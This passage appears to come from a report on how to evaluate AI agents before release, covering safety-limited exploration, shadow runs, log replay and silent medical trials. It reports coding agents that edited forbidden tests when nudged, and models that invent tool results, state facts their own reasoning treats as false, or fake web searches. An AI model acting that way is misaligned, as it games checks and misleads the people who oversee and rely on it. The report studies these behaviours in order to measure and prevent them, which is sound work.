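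These predictions depend on a statistical model as well as the random draws. If a run has ten tool calls, only one run in 1,024 will by chance contain no reviews, so about two of the 2,280 runs would show how the agent performs without them. To compare a policy with never reviewing, the researchers therefore have to model how the effects of a review vary between situations, and their intervals are valid only if that model is right. They can estimate the effect of one review, with later reviews still left to chance, without assuming such a model.

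In another experiment, each time a coding agent's submission failed, the researchers randomly sent it either a neutral note or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules forbade. The encouragement raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. The researchers could use a probability of 1/2 throughout because an experiment like this harms nobody when it is run on a benchmark.

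For the support agent, it is more useful to make the random draw after the agent proposes an action. The new agent would propose about 200 deletions in the 1,000 disputed cases. The company could send 95% of these to staff and let 5% run directly. That gives 10 deletions and about 5 harmed customers, as before, but every deletion is one the new agent chose.

Arena, a company that ranks AI models by how they perform for users of its website, has since 2026 randomly chosen which model runs the agent in each live session. It then compares outcomes such as users' approval and how quickly the agent recovers from errors. In one week its agents issued 2 million tool calls across 128,244 sessions. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) concludes that choosing among model families for deployment would still require a live randomised trial of this kind. But Arena randomises the model, not its actions,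 so its records still lack any action that no model takes.

### Whether the risk is acceptable

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) apply three principles from research ethics to software that automatically experiments on its users. The principles are that an operator should respect users' autonomy, minimise the risk to them and distribute that risk fairly. Bird and colleagues consider this urgent because such software is spreading to services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare.

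Random deletion is unfair because a few account owners bear the harm while the company and its future customers get the benefit. Although a random draw treats all disputed accounts equally, their owners are not typical customers. Some are in a dispute because a thief has taken over their account, and an exploratory deletion would complete the loss. Stripe's experiment has a milder version of this problem. The merchant loses the goods when a fraudulent payment goes through, but Stripe could in principle compensate the merchant for a loss it knowingly allowed.

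Consent is even harder to get. Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation*, observes that social scientists often experiment on people without their consent, sometimes with adverse effects and often from a position of much greater power. In both lending experiments, nobody told the applicants that chance had played a part in the decision, though they had at least asked for the loan. In a disputed deletion, the person asking may not be the rightful owner, and the rightful owner may not know that the conversation is taking place. The company cannot get the owner's consent then because it does not know who the owner is. It could only ask all customers in advance, and few would read the question.

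The common reply that companies experiment all the time is a weak defence of an action that the company has blocked because it expects harm. *Experiments and Consent* (2019), written in response to an objection to Uber's testing of self-driving cars on public roads, argues that most fields outside academia and medicine neither require informed consent nor customarily ask for it. That is true of most changes to a website, but the existence of a custom doesn't justify it.

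A better reply is that the block may be harming people. Senthil Nathan notes that when Stripe wrongly blocks a payment, the merchant loses revenue and perhaps the customer. The South African lender was turning away applicants who would have been better off with a loan. Such harm seldom appears in the record, because nobody sees what would have happened without the block. In the running example, the people harmed are the rightful owners who have to wait for staff to delete a hijacked account. If the company never tests its block, it will never find out how many of them there are or how much the delay harms them.

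The strength of this reply depends on how unsure the company is. A fraud filter certainly blocks some honest payments, and a lender cannot know how rejected applicants would have fared, so a small experiment in either case can change a rule that affects many people. The support company already expects half of the deletions to do harm. By exploring, it might find that the true figure is 40% or 60%, but it would be unlikely to find that deleting disputed accounts is harmless, and waiting for staff is a minor harm compared with a permanent loss.

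The company's case would be much stronger if it could undo the deletions. It could hide each account, keep a copy for 60 days and restore it if the owner complains. Most of the evidence would then come from complaints, and most of the harm would be a temporary loss of access. Owners who did not notice within 60 days would still lose everything, and they would not have complained, so the company would have to contact every owner before erasing the copy.

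## Choosing exploration probabilities under a safety limit

So far the company has picked an exploration rate and then worked out the resulting precision and harm. It can instead set a limit on the expected loss and calculate which exploration probabilities give the most precise estimate within that limit. These probabilities make up an exploration policy, which the company runs while it collects data.

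### Exploring where the policies differ

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, solve this problem for a company that wants to know how much better or worse a new policy is than the old one. The variance of the weighted estimate depends partly on the outcomes of the actions, which nobody knows in advance, so they replace the outcomes with an upper bound. They then minimise what is left:

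Σ [π₁(a) − π₀(a)]² / πₑ(a)

where π₀ is the old policy, π₁ the new one and πₑ the exploration policy. An action that both policies take equally often adds nothing to the sum because it cannot affect the difference between them. For any other action, a small increase in πₑ(a) lowers the sum by [π₁(a) − π₀(a)]²/πₑ(a)² per unit of probability. At the best allocation this gain is the same for every action, since otherwise it would help to move probability from one action to another. Without a safety limit, the company should therefore explore each action in proportion to how much the two policies differ on it.

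The safety limit requires the expected reward during exploration to be at least 1 − ε times the old policy's. If the company knows nothing about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1, the limit has to hold for every possible set of rewards. This is the case exactly when

πₑ(a) ≥ (1 − ε) π₀(a) for every action.

If an action's probability fell below this floor, the limit would fail when that action earns 1 and all the others earn 0.

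Wan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three actions. The old policy takes them with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the new one with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With ε = 0.2, the floors are 0.32, 0.08 and 0.40, which leaves 0.20 to distribute. Both policies give the third action the same probability, so it stays at its floor. For each of the first two actions, the policies' probabilities differ by 0.3, so ideally each would get 0.30, but the first cannot go below 0.32. The remaining 0.20 therefore goes to the second action.

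| Exploration policy | Probabilities | Variance term | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 1.13 | Yes |
| 80% old policy, 20% new policy | 0.34, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.83 | Yes |
| A/B test, half and half | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Best within the limit | 0.32, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Best without a limit | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.36 | No |

The simple 80/20 mixture needs 37% more trials than the best safe policy for the same precision because it assigns half of its free 0.20 probability to the third action. In simulations with ten actions and 500 trials, Wan and colleagues found that their method had lower error than such a mixture and was more likely to detect a real improvement. A/B tests were slightly more precise under the strictest limits, but they broke those limits.

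The newest version of the rule, from *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026), also uses what the company already knows about outcomes. It multiplies the difference between the policies by the typical error of a model that predicts each action's outcome. If that error were twice as large for the second action as for the first, the second would get two-thirds of the trials and the first one-third. In simulated tests, the paper's best design needed 39% to 51% of the traffic to match the accuracy of a balanced A/B test. The design also gives every action a small minimum probability, called a "safety backoff", which protects the estimate against missing actions but does not protect customers.

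### What the rule does for the support agent

The support company's two agents differ by 0.2 on both deletion and handover to staff in disputed cases, so without a limit, the best comparison requires deleting half of the disputed accounts. In 100,000 sessions, there would be 500 deletions and about 250 harmed customers, 2.5 times as many as if the company simply launched the new agent.

With a worst-case limit of ε = 0.01, the exploration policy must hand over at least 99% of disputed cases, so it deletes 1% of the accounts. This is the same flat 1% as in the previous section, with 10 deletions and about 5 harmed customers. The calculation adds nothing here because deletion is the only risky action. It would help if the company had to divide the limit among deletions, large refunds and changes of email address.

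The need for a limit is even clearer when the company wants to measure the new agent's harm rate on its own. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) derives the best exploration policy for estimating how often one target policy produces some outcome. Each action's probability should be proportional to the target policy's probability of choosing it times the square root of the probability that the action produces the outcome. In the paper's example, a streaming service recommends items, and the outcome is that a user plays the recommended item. The most informative recommendations are then also popular ones, and the exploration policy serves users better than the target policy would.

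When the outcome being measured is harm, the same formula gives harmful actions higher probabilities. In the running example, handing a case to staff never does harm, so its probability would be zero and the company would delete all 1,000 disputed accounts. Evaluating the agent this way would harm about 500 customers, when the agent itself would have harmed 100.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent's early actions affect which situations it meets later, so an exploration policy for long runs has to take later steps into account. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) work backwards from the last step, where choosing the probabilities is a one-step problem like the one above. At the step before, they include for each action the expected outcome of the rest of the run and the uncertainty those later steps will add to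 the estimate. This again gives a one-step problem, and they repeat the procedure until they reach the start.

Their safety limit applies to costs, which they record separately from the outcome they want to estimate. The expected cost of exploration may be at most 1 + ε times the expected cost of running the target policy:

J(πₑ) ≤ (1 + ε) J(π₁)

where J is the expected total cost of a run. Their method enforces this in every situation and at every step, which is stricter than enforcing it over whole runs. Some exploration policy always meets the limit because the target policy itself does. For the same reason, the best one is at least as precise as running the target policy.

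Chen and colleagues also use a weaker coverage condition than usual. An exploration policy may leave out an action if the target policy never takes it or if the expected outcome from that action onward is zero. The estimate stays correct on average because the missing action would have contributed zero. When the outcome is harm, the company can leave out actions that never lead to harm, such as handing a case to staff. It could not leave out changing an email address, which is harmless in itself, because the agent might later send a password to the wrong person. It also could not leave out dangerous actions such as deletions, so the weaker condition does not help with those.

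The method was tested with ε = 0 on five simulated robot tasks, using 30 target policies per task and 30 runs of the experiment per policy. The table gives results relative to running the target policy, which counts as 1 in every column. The last column is for an earlier method that minimises variance and ignores cost.

| Robot task | Variance | Cost per run | Total cost for equal accuracy | Total cost when ignoring safety |
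|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Hopper | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.03 |

The earlier method had slightly lower variance on every task, but its runs incurred 40% to 74% more cost than the target policy's. On three of the five tasks, running the target policy for longer would have incurred less cost. In a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, the new method reached the same accuracy as the target policy at 51% to 53% less cost, according to the paper's appendix tables, though the main text gives 57.5%.

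These savings are unlikely to carry over to the support agent. The grid world had randomly generated rewards and costs, and in the robot tasks the cost was the size of the robot's movements. An action could therefore provide a lot of information about the outcome and still have a low cost. When the outcome to be estimated is the harm itself, the informative actions are the ones with high costs.

In that case, the harm needed to reach a given precision has a lower bound. Let c be the probability that an action does harm in a given situation. The sums below are over situations and actions, weighted by how common each situation is. Exploring for n sessions harms about n Σ πₑc customers, and for rare harms the weighted estimate has a squared standard error of about (1/n) Σ π₁²c/πₑ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two quantities is at least (Σ π₁c)², the square of the new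 agent's harm rate. For the support agent this is 0.001² = 0.000001, which the flat exploration rates in the previous section already achieved. Better probabilities could reduce the number of sessions the company needs, but not the number of customers it harms for a given precision. To harm fewer customers, it needs a better estimator or evidence from elsewhere, such as a shadow run.

The support company also lacks the kind of data the method uses. Chen and colleagues calculate the exploration policy from 1,000 logged runs by 30 policies, ranging from untrained to well trained, so their data already contains many bad actions and their costs. When there is too little logged data, they recommend running the target policy as a safe fallback, but for the support company that would mean launching the agent it is trying to check.

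### Earning credit for risky actions

A limit can also apply to the running total instead of to each step. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) assumes that the operator has a default policy with a known, acceptable safety score, where higher is safer. After any number of runs, the total score must be at least 1 − α times what the default policy would have scored. The algorithm, also called SaVeR, tracks the surplus over this minimum. While the surplus is positive, it runs a policy that gathers information. When the surplus goes negative, it runs the default policy until the surplus is positive again. To keep the estimate of the surplus cautious, it subtracts a margin for uncertainty from the observed scores.

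In one experiment with 11 actions, the default action had a safety score of 0.5 and the best action 0.9. The others scored only 0.02 to 0.03, but their outcomes varied enormously, so they needed the most trials. SaVeR took the best action often enough to offset many of the unsafe ones, keeping its total safety score close to the required minimum. The method of Wan and colleagues stayed well above the minimum and had a larger error. Suppose the minimum is 25% below the default, or an average of 0.375 per trial. Each use of the best action scores 0.525 above that, and each unsafe action scores about 0.35 below it, so two uses of the best action offset three unsafe ones.

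Mukherjee and colleagues prove that data collection under a safety limit cannot always match the precision of unrestricted collection. Their counterexample has a default action with a safety score of 0.5, a slightly safer action with a score of 0.5 + α, and an unsafe action with a score of 0. The unsafe action's outcome has a variance of 0.25, against 0.001 for the other two. If α is 0.1 and the target policy takes all three actions equally often, the most informative design assigns 89% of its trials to the unsafe action. The safety limit requires an average score of at least 0.45, so the unsafe action can get at most 25% of trials, even if all the others go to the safer action. The safe design needs more than three times as many trials for the same precision, and this disadvantage does not disappear as the data grow.

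The support agent has the same problem, since the action with the least certain outcome is also the dangerous one. Mukherjee and colleagues find that safe collection does keep up when there are enough trials. The number required depends on α, on how variable the outcomes are and on how far the worst possible policy falls short of the default. They say that a stricter limit requires more trials, but in their printed inequality the required number falls as α shrinks, so the general finding is more useful than the formula.

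### What the limits allow

"Safe" means something different in each of these methods. Chen and colleagues measure exploration against the target policy, which makes sense if the operator would otherwise evaluate that policy by running it. But the support company does not yet know whether the new agent is safe enough to run. With ε = 0, the limit lets exploration harm as many people as the new agent would, about 100 in 100,000 sessions. The limit allows more harm when the agent is more dangerous, and would rise to 500 if the new agent deleted every disputed account.

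Wan et al. and Mukherjee et al. measure exploration against the existing policy, which the operator knows from experience. This is a better standard, but the result depends on whether the company measures harm or counts harmless sessions. The old support agent in the example does no harm, so a limit of 1 + ε times its harm is zero and would forbid exploration altogether. If the company counts harmless sessions instead, the old agent scores 100%, and ε = 0.01 allows harm in 1% of sessions.

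That 1% limit allows much more harm if the company uses its old record to relax it, as Wan and colleagues propose. In the strict version, the floor applies to each situation separately, so exploration deletes at most 1% of disputed accounts. The relaxed version limits only the average over all sessions, so 1,000 sessions may end in harm. Only 1,000 sessions involve disputed accounts, and the old record shows that the other 99,000 go well, so the limit no longer restricts deletions at all. The best comparison would again delete half of the disputed accounts and harm about 250 people, while staying within the limit. To keep deletions at 10, the company would have to set ε at 0.0001.

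An absolute limit avoids these problems. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) requires a policy to perform better than a fixed threshold with a stated probability, even when some actions are new. Chen and colleagues object that an absolute limit may be impossible to meet. The support company can always meet one, because it can hand every disputed case to staff. Suppose it limits the expected harm from exploration to five people, even if every deletion does harm. It can then make five deletions, and its estimate of the harm rate will be about 0.001 ± 0.0012, which is too imprecise to distinguish an agent at the limit from a harmless one.

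All of these limits apply to averages, so they don't rule out a single catastrophe. Suppose one deletion in 100,000 triggers a fault that wipes 20,000 other accounts. This adds only 0.2 accounts to the expected loss from each deletion. Ten exploratory deletions would have an expected loss of about 7 accounts, 5 from ordinary harm and 2 from the fault, which is within a limit of 10. The exploration would almost certainly reveal nothing about the fault, but there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance that 20,000 customers lost their accounts. The deletion of PocketOS's database and backups shows that one command can do far more damage than the average one. A guarantee that holds "with 95% probability" doesn't rule out such a catastrophe either, if the 95% describes the operator's confidence about the average.

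### Hard limits

A safety limit can be average or hard. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines an average limit as one that keeps the expected total cost below a threshold, and a hard limit as one that requires h(s) ≤ 0 in every state s, where h is above zero if the state violates the safety rule. Under a hard limit, good sessions cannot make up for even one violation. Average limits are also difficult to keep in practice. According to *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), methods that learn from other policies' data often exceed their cost limits, both while collecting data and in deployment.

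To enforce a hard limit, the operator has to know which states are safe and which actions might lead out of them. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier methods for enforcing such limits need a model of how each action changes the state, and that the model's errors can accumulate over many steps. One of these methods also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Neither requirement is easy to meet when an agent's actions affect other people and other companies' software.

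An operator who needs a strict safety limit has to enforce it with a fixed rule in the software, because learning the limit from safe runs does not guarantee that a policy will stay within it. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains a policy to imitate a record in which no run reached an unsafe state, but the policy may still give some probability to actions outside that record. The paper therefore does not rely on this policy to collect new data.

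Even a perfect hard limit protects people by leaving some actions untried. If the rule forbids deleting disputed accounts, exploration will leave the same gap in the record as the old agent did. A narrower rule can allow some evidence to be collected while still preventing the worst accidents. Suppose the software blocks the deletion of any account that holds data shared with other customers, which covers 40% of disputed accounts. The company explores the other 60% and, with enough data, finds that half of those deletions do harm. The new agent's harm rate from these accounts is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0006. For the untested accounts, the company must assume that every deletion does harm, which adds 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0008 and brings the total to 0.0014, above the limit of 0.001. But if the company keeps the same block in place after launch, the new agent cannot delete the untested accounts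 either, and the harm rate is 0.0006.

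## Shadow runs and replayed logs

Exploration gets its evidence by harming customers. A company can avoid this harm and still find out what a new agent would do by having it propose actions that are never executed. In a shadow run, the new and old agents both receive each real request as it arrives, but only the old agent's actions take effect. In a log replay, the company later gives the new agent recorded situations and asks what it would do next.

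### What the two procedures record

Both procedures record the situation, the old agent's action and its outcome, and the new agent's proposal, but not what the proposal would have led to.

In the running example, a shadow run of 100,000 sessions lets the company estimate the 20% deletion rate from about 200 proposed deletions. It gives no evidence about the 50% figure, because the old agent hands all of those cases to staff.

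The company's best estimate of the harm comes from what staff find when they settle the disputes. If the person asking for the deletion is not the owner in 100 of the 200 cases, the company has reason to expect that deletion would cause harm in about half of them. This prediction could be wrong, because staff can misjudge who owns an account and can't foresee every effect of a deletion, such as the loss of data shared with other customers. The shadow run shows which accounts the new agent would delete, so the company can limit any later exploration to those.

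Replay is more flexible than a shadow run because the company can try several candidates on the same cases and sample each one many times. But the systems the agent consults may have changed since the cases were logged. An agent that looks up an account from a dispute in March may find the dispute settled, and the company is then testing it on a different case. In a shadow run, both agents look up the account at about the same time.

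*DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running predictive models inside a hospital's records system, adds that running a model silently shows whether the data feeds work and can reveal that test cases were chosen with hindsight. The support company would make that mistake if it replayed only the cases that staff later labelled as disputes. The new agent has to act before the label exists, and it will also handle disputes that nobody noticed.

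Neither procedure needs the old agent's propensities to provide evidence about choices. *Causal Judge Evaluation* shows how much this can help. In tests on 4,961 recorded prompts, the old model's responses fell within the range typical of a clearly different model only 19% to 49% of the time. Reweighting the old responses ranked pairs of models no better than chance. Having each model write new responses and scoring them with a calibrated automatic judge ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The tests used GPT-5's rating of each response as the ground truth, so the result concerns the quality of the text, not its effect on users.

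### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether log replay can forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave after release. As in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6, the candidate model wrote new replies in past ChatGPT conversations. The researchers picked the messages for it to answer at random. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to inventing a tool's results. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After release, the same grader checked the new model's real replies.

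The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so the rates may not hold for them.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the procedure. GPT-5.4 was in service by then, but nobody on the team inspected the production data used to check the forecasts until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the results.

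The researchers compared replay with a test that OpenAI already used, a set of real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and the selected prompts for 7 (54%). For GPT-5.4 alone, replay was right on all four and the selected prompts on two. Three of the selected prompts' six misses were on extremist content. None of the models had produced any in response to these prompts, so the test could not show whether it would become more or less common. Including smaller changes narrows the gap, with replay right on 20 of 27 and the selected prompts on 16.

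Developers can also use replay to forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The table shows two good forecasts and three poor ones, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
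|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts that the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and a test of the average score found no advantage (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favours the assumption of no change. Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

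An operator can't use that split directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. But assuming no change can never give a warning, whereas replay correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple. For the support company, replay is clearly better. If the company assumed no change, it would expect the new agent to delete no disputed accounts, as the old one did, and a replay would immediately show that this is wrong.

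The worst forecast was for the calculator trick, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Assuming no change would have given a figure only about three times too low. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own past conversations with users. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the software and tools around the model. They then compared these replies with the ones GPT-5.4 had written in GPT-5.2's conversations. Both sets of replies were produced with the same software, so the difference between them came from changes in what users were asking and in the conversations so far.

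The researchers suspect that the largest errors came mainly from their use of different sampling software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tool responses are harder to reproduce because they depend on files and websites that keep changing. For coding agents, the team had a language model invent the responses.

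Before trusting a replay, a company can test it by replaying the old agent on that agent's own logs. The old support agent never deleted a disputed account, so if it proposes deleting one in the replay, its information or tools there differ from those it had in service. A shadow run avoids part of this problem if it uses the same software the new agent will use in service.

Changes in traffic also mattered in this study, though less. Under the same model, rates often varied more from week to week than they changed between releases, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think using only the most recent conversations would have been better. They also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in place of private records. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and WildChat correctly showed which of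 two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. An outside auditor could use such data to rank models roughly, but is unlikely to get a rate precise enough to certify.

### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. If it doesn't appear, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 per million, 30 times the true rate. The company would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of these failures daily.

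Someone also has to notice the failure among all the other replies. When Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their automated audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. It found none in about 700,000 conversations, which under that assumption let them rule out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000. The same audit, applied in retrospect to replayed conversations for GPT-5.1, would have found the calculator trick before release, but that trick was fairly common.

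The company can replay a larger share of the conversations that seem risky, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This saves computation as long as the old conversations contain the situations that trigger the failure. If the new agent has a tool the old one lacked, users may not yet have asked for anything that would lead the agent to misuse it.

Rare consequences, such as a deletion setting off a fault that wipes other accounts, will never show up in a shadow run, however long it lasts.

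### Why the evidence ends after one step

OpenAI's replay stops after one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns of a chat did not noticeably improve the forecasts. In an agent's task, however, each step often depends on the result of the one before. Once the new agent proposes something the old agent did not do, the rest of the record shows only what followed the old agent's action.

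For the support agent, this can make even the 20% wrong. Suppose the new agent deletes the account immediately in only 5% of disputed cases. In another 30%, it first asks the customer a security question, then deletes the account in half of those cases after hearing the answer. It would still delete 20% of the accounts (5% + 15%). But the old agent hands all these cases to staff immediately, so the customer never sees the question and the record contains no answer. In 1,000 disputed cases, the shadow run will show 50 deletions and 300 questions, although the new agent would delete 200 accounts if it were live.

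A company that counts only the deletions will estimate the rate at 5%. Even if it assumes that every deletion does harm, its upper bound will be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, half the permitted harm rate, and it will certify an agent whose true rate is 0.001. To be safe, it has to treat the unfinished cases as possible deletions too. The upper bound is then 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.0035, which is 3.5 times the permitted rate, so the company can't certify the agent.

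Steps that only read data don't cause this problem, because reading normally changes nothing. During a shadow run, the new agent can look up an order or read an account's history, and the evidence remains valid until the agent proposes to change something or send a message. The company has to enforce this limit in the software by giving the shadow agent read-only access. Otherwise, the agent could delete accounts during the test and cause the harm the test is meant to avoid.

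The company could also ask the new agent for a proposal in the next recorded situation, as if it had taken the old agent's action. Each proposal is valid evidence about that one situation. But the situations come from the old agent's runs, and the new agent will often create others. For example, the old record contains no customer who has just answered a security question, perhaps with information stolen from the owner.

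As with missing actions, the problem gets worse as runs get longer. Two agents that choose different actions at 5% of steps will agree on every step of a 20-step run only 36% of the time.

### Forking real runs

Gonuguntla measured how quickly recorded runs become invalid when another model takes over. The test used coding agents that fix reported faults in real software projects, with a limit of 50 steps. The agents ran on two versions of the language model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. After one model's run ended, Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through it, rebuilt the state of the software by repeating the recorded commands, and let the other model continue from there. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same success or error code as before.

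At each of these forks, a control run continued with the original model, because a model may not repeat its actions even when it is set to always choose the most probable next word. In the early controls, the small model's first action differed from its recorded action in 35% of cases, and the large model's in 6%. Gonuguntla attributes such differences to how the models were compressed and served. When the other model took over at the early fork, the first action differed in 74% to 77% of cases.

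The table gives the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first difference. A replay would present the new model with the right situation only for these steps.

| Original model | Point of the fork | Other model continues | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% of the run | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small | 70% of the run | 34.4% | 62.7% |
| Large | 30% of the run | 8.0% | 73.8% |
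| Large | 70% of the run | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, 92% to 97% of the recorded situations no longer applied. The measure is strict because it counts two commands as different if their text differs at all, even when they do the same thing. Some of the later situations may therefore have been close enough to the real ones to be useful. But a strict measure would also affect the controls, which matched the record for much longer.

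Gonuguntla then tested whether records could at least predict the result of a switch. The prediction for each switched run was the second model's result when it did the whole task alone. These predictions were correct in 97% to 100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. They were wrong in all five cases where either the predicted or the actual result was a success, missing all three successes that followed a switch and predicting two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

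Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were also weak by current standards, solving 0% to 3% of the tasks when run alone. Each round used only 30 tasks from a single collection. More capable models might agree with each other more often, or find a wider range of solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how badly replay would rank good agents. The finding about invalid situations is stronger because it rests on hundreds of forks and held in all six rounds.

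The results are compatible with OpenAI's because the two studies predicted different things. Williams and colleagues predicted one reply in a situation that had really occurred, and their forecasts were often useful. Gonuguntla predicted everything that happened after the switch. The support company can use a replay as Williams and colleagues did, to count how often the agent proposes a deletion as its next action. To follow the agent further, it needs an environment that responds to what the agent does. Gonuguntla could provide one by rebuilding a software project for every fork, but the company can't recreate a real customer that way.

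### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call shadow runs silent trials. A model makes predictions from current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them don't see the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which of them had an obstruction that would need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions.

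On past patients, the model had given an obstructed kidney a higher score than an unobstructed one 90% of the time. In the silent trial this figure fell to 50%, which is no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model marked every kidney as obstructed, so its warnings would have been useless if the hospital had put it straight into use.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the figure only to 51%. The main cause was the image format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the figure to about 85%. As in OpenAI's study, a technical mismatch hurt performance more than a change in the cases did. After retraining, the model reached 91% to 92% in a second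 silent trial with new patients.

Kwong and colleagues could measure the model's accuracy because its predictions did not affect the outcome. Clinicians decided about surgery without seeing the predictions, and the researchers compared the two afterwards. Accuracy is harder to measure after launch. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* that an effective model can appear to get worse when its warnings lead clinicians to prevent the outcomes it predicted. But the Toronto trial judged the model against the surgeons' own decisions, so the model could at best match them.

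The review by El Arab and colleagues includes only 18 studies of how medical AI performs after development, few of them silent trials. In one silent run, a model for blood-culture tests performed stably even as conditions in the hospital changed. Silent trials can therefore confirm earlier results as well as overturn them. Their methods and terminology still vary between trials.

A silent trial doesn't show what happens when a model's recommended action is carried out. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* replayed 493 hospital admissions and had a language model choose antibiotics for each patient. The model followed a set of prescribing rules more closely than the clinicians did and chose unnecessary broad-spectrum drugs less often. No patient was treated on the model's advice, and the paper draws no conclusion about safety or recovery.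 The support agent's 200 proposed deletions also lack observed outcomes.

Silent trials also don't show how people respond to the model. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent run can estimate how many alerts a model will produce. That estimate may not hold for long after launch. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that warned clinicians of possible errors at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The share of visits that began with a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, as clinicians learned to avoid the errors that triggered alerts. A silent run would not have shown this drop, because clinicians would have had no alerts to learn from.

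Clinicians also filter the advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics and found harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians' final notes contained 67 such recommendations. A silent run would have shown how often the advice was harmful, but not how much of it clinicians would accept. This limit matters for any agent whose proposals go to a person for approval.

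Good advice may not improve patients' outcomes, even when clinicians follow it. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients at Penda's clinics, reported by the medical information service epocrates, also found better diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only a trial in which the advice affected real patients' care could have measured this difference.

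## Releasing to a few users first

A shadow run doesn't carry out the new agent's actions. To see their effects, a company has to let the agent act, and it can limit any damage by starting with a few users. In a canary release, the new version serves a small share of real users while the company watches the results and keeps the old version ready to take over.

### Comparing the new version with the old

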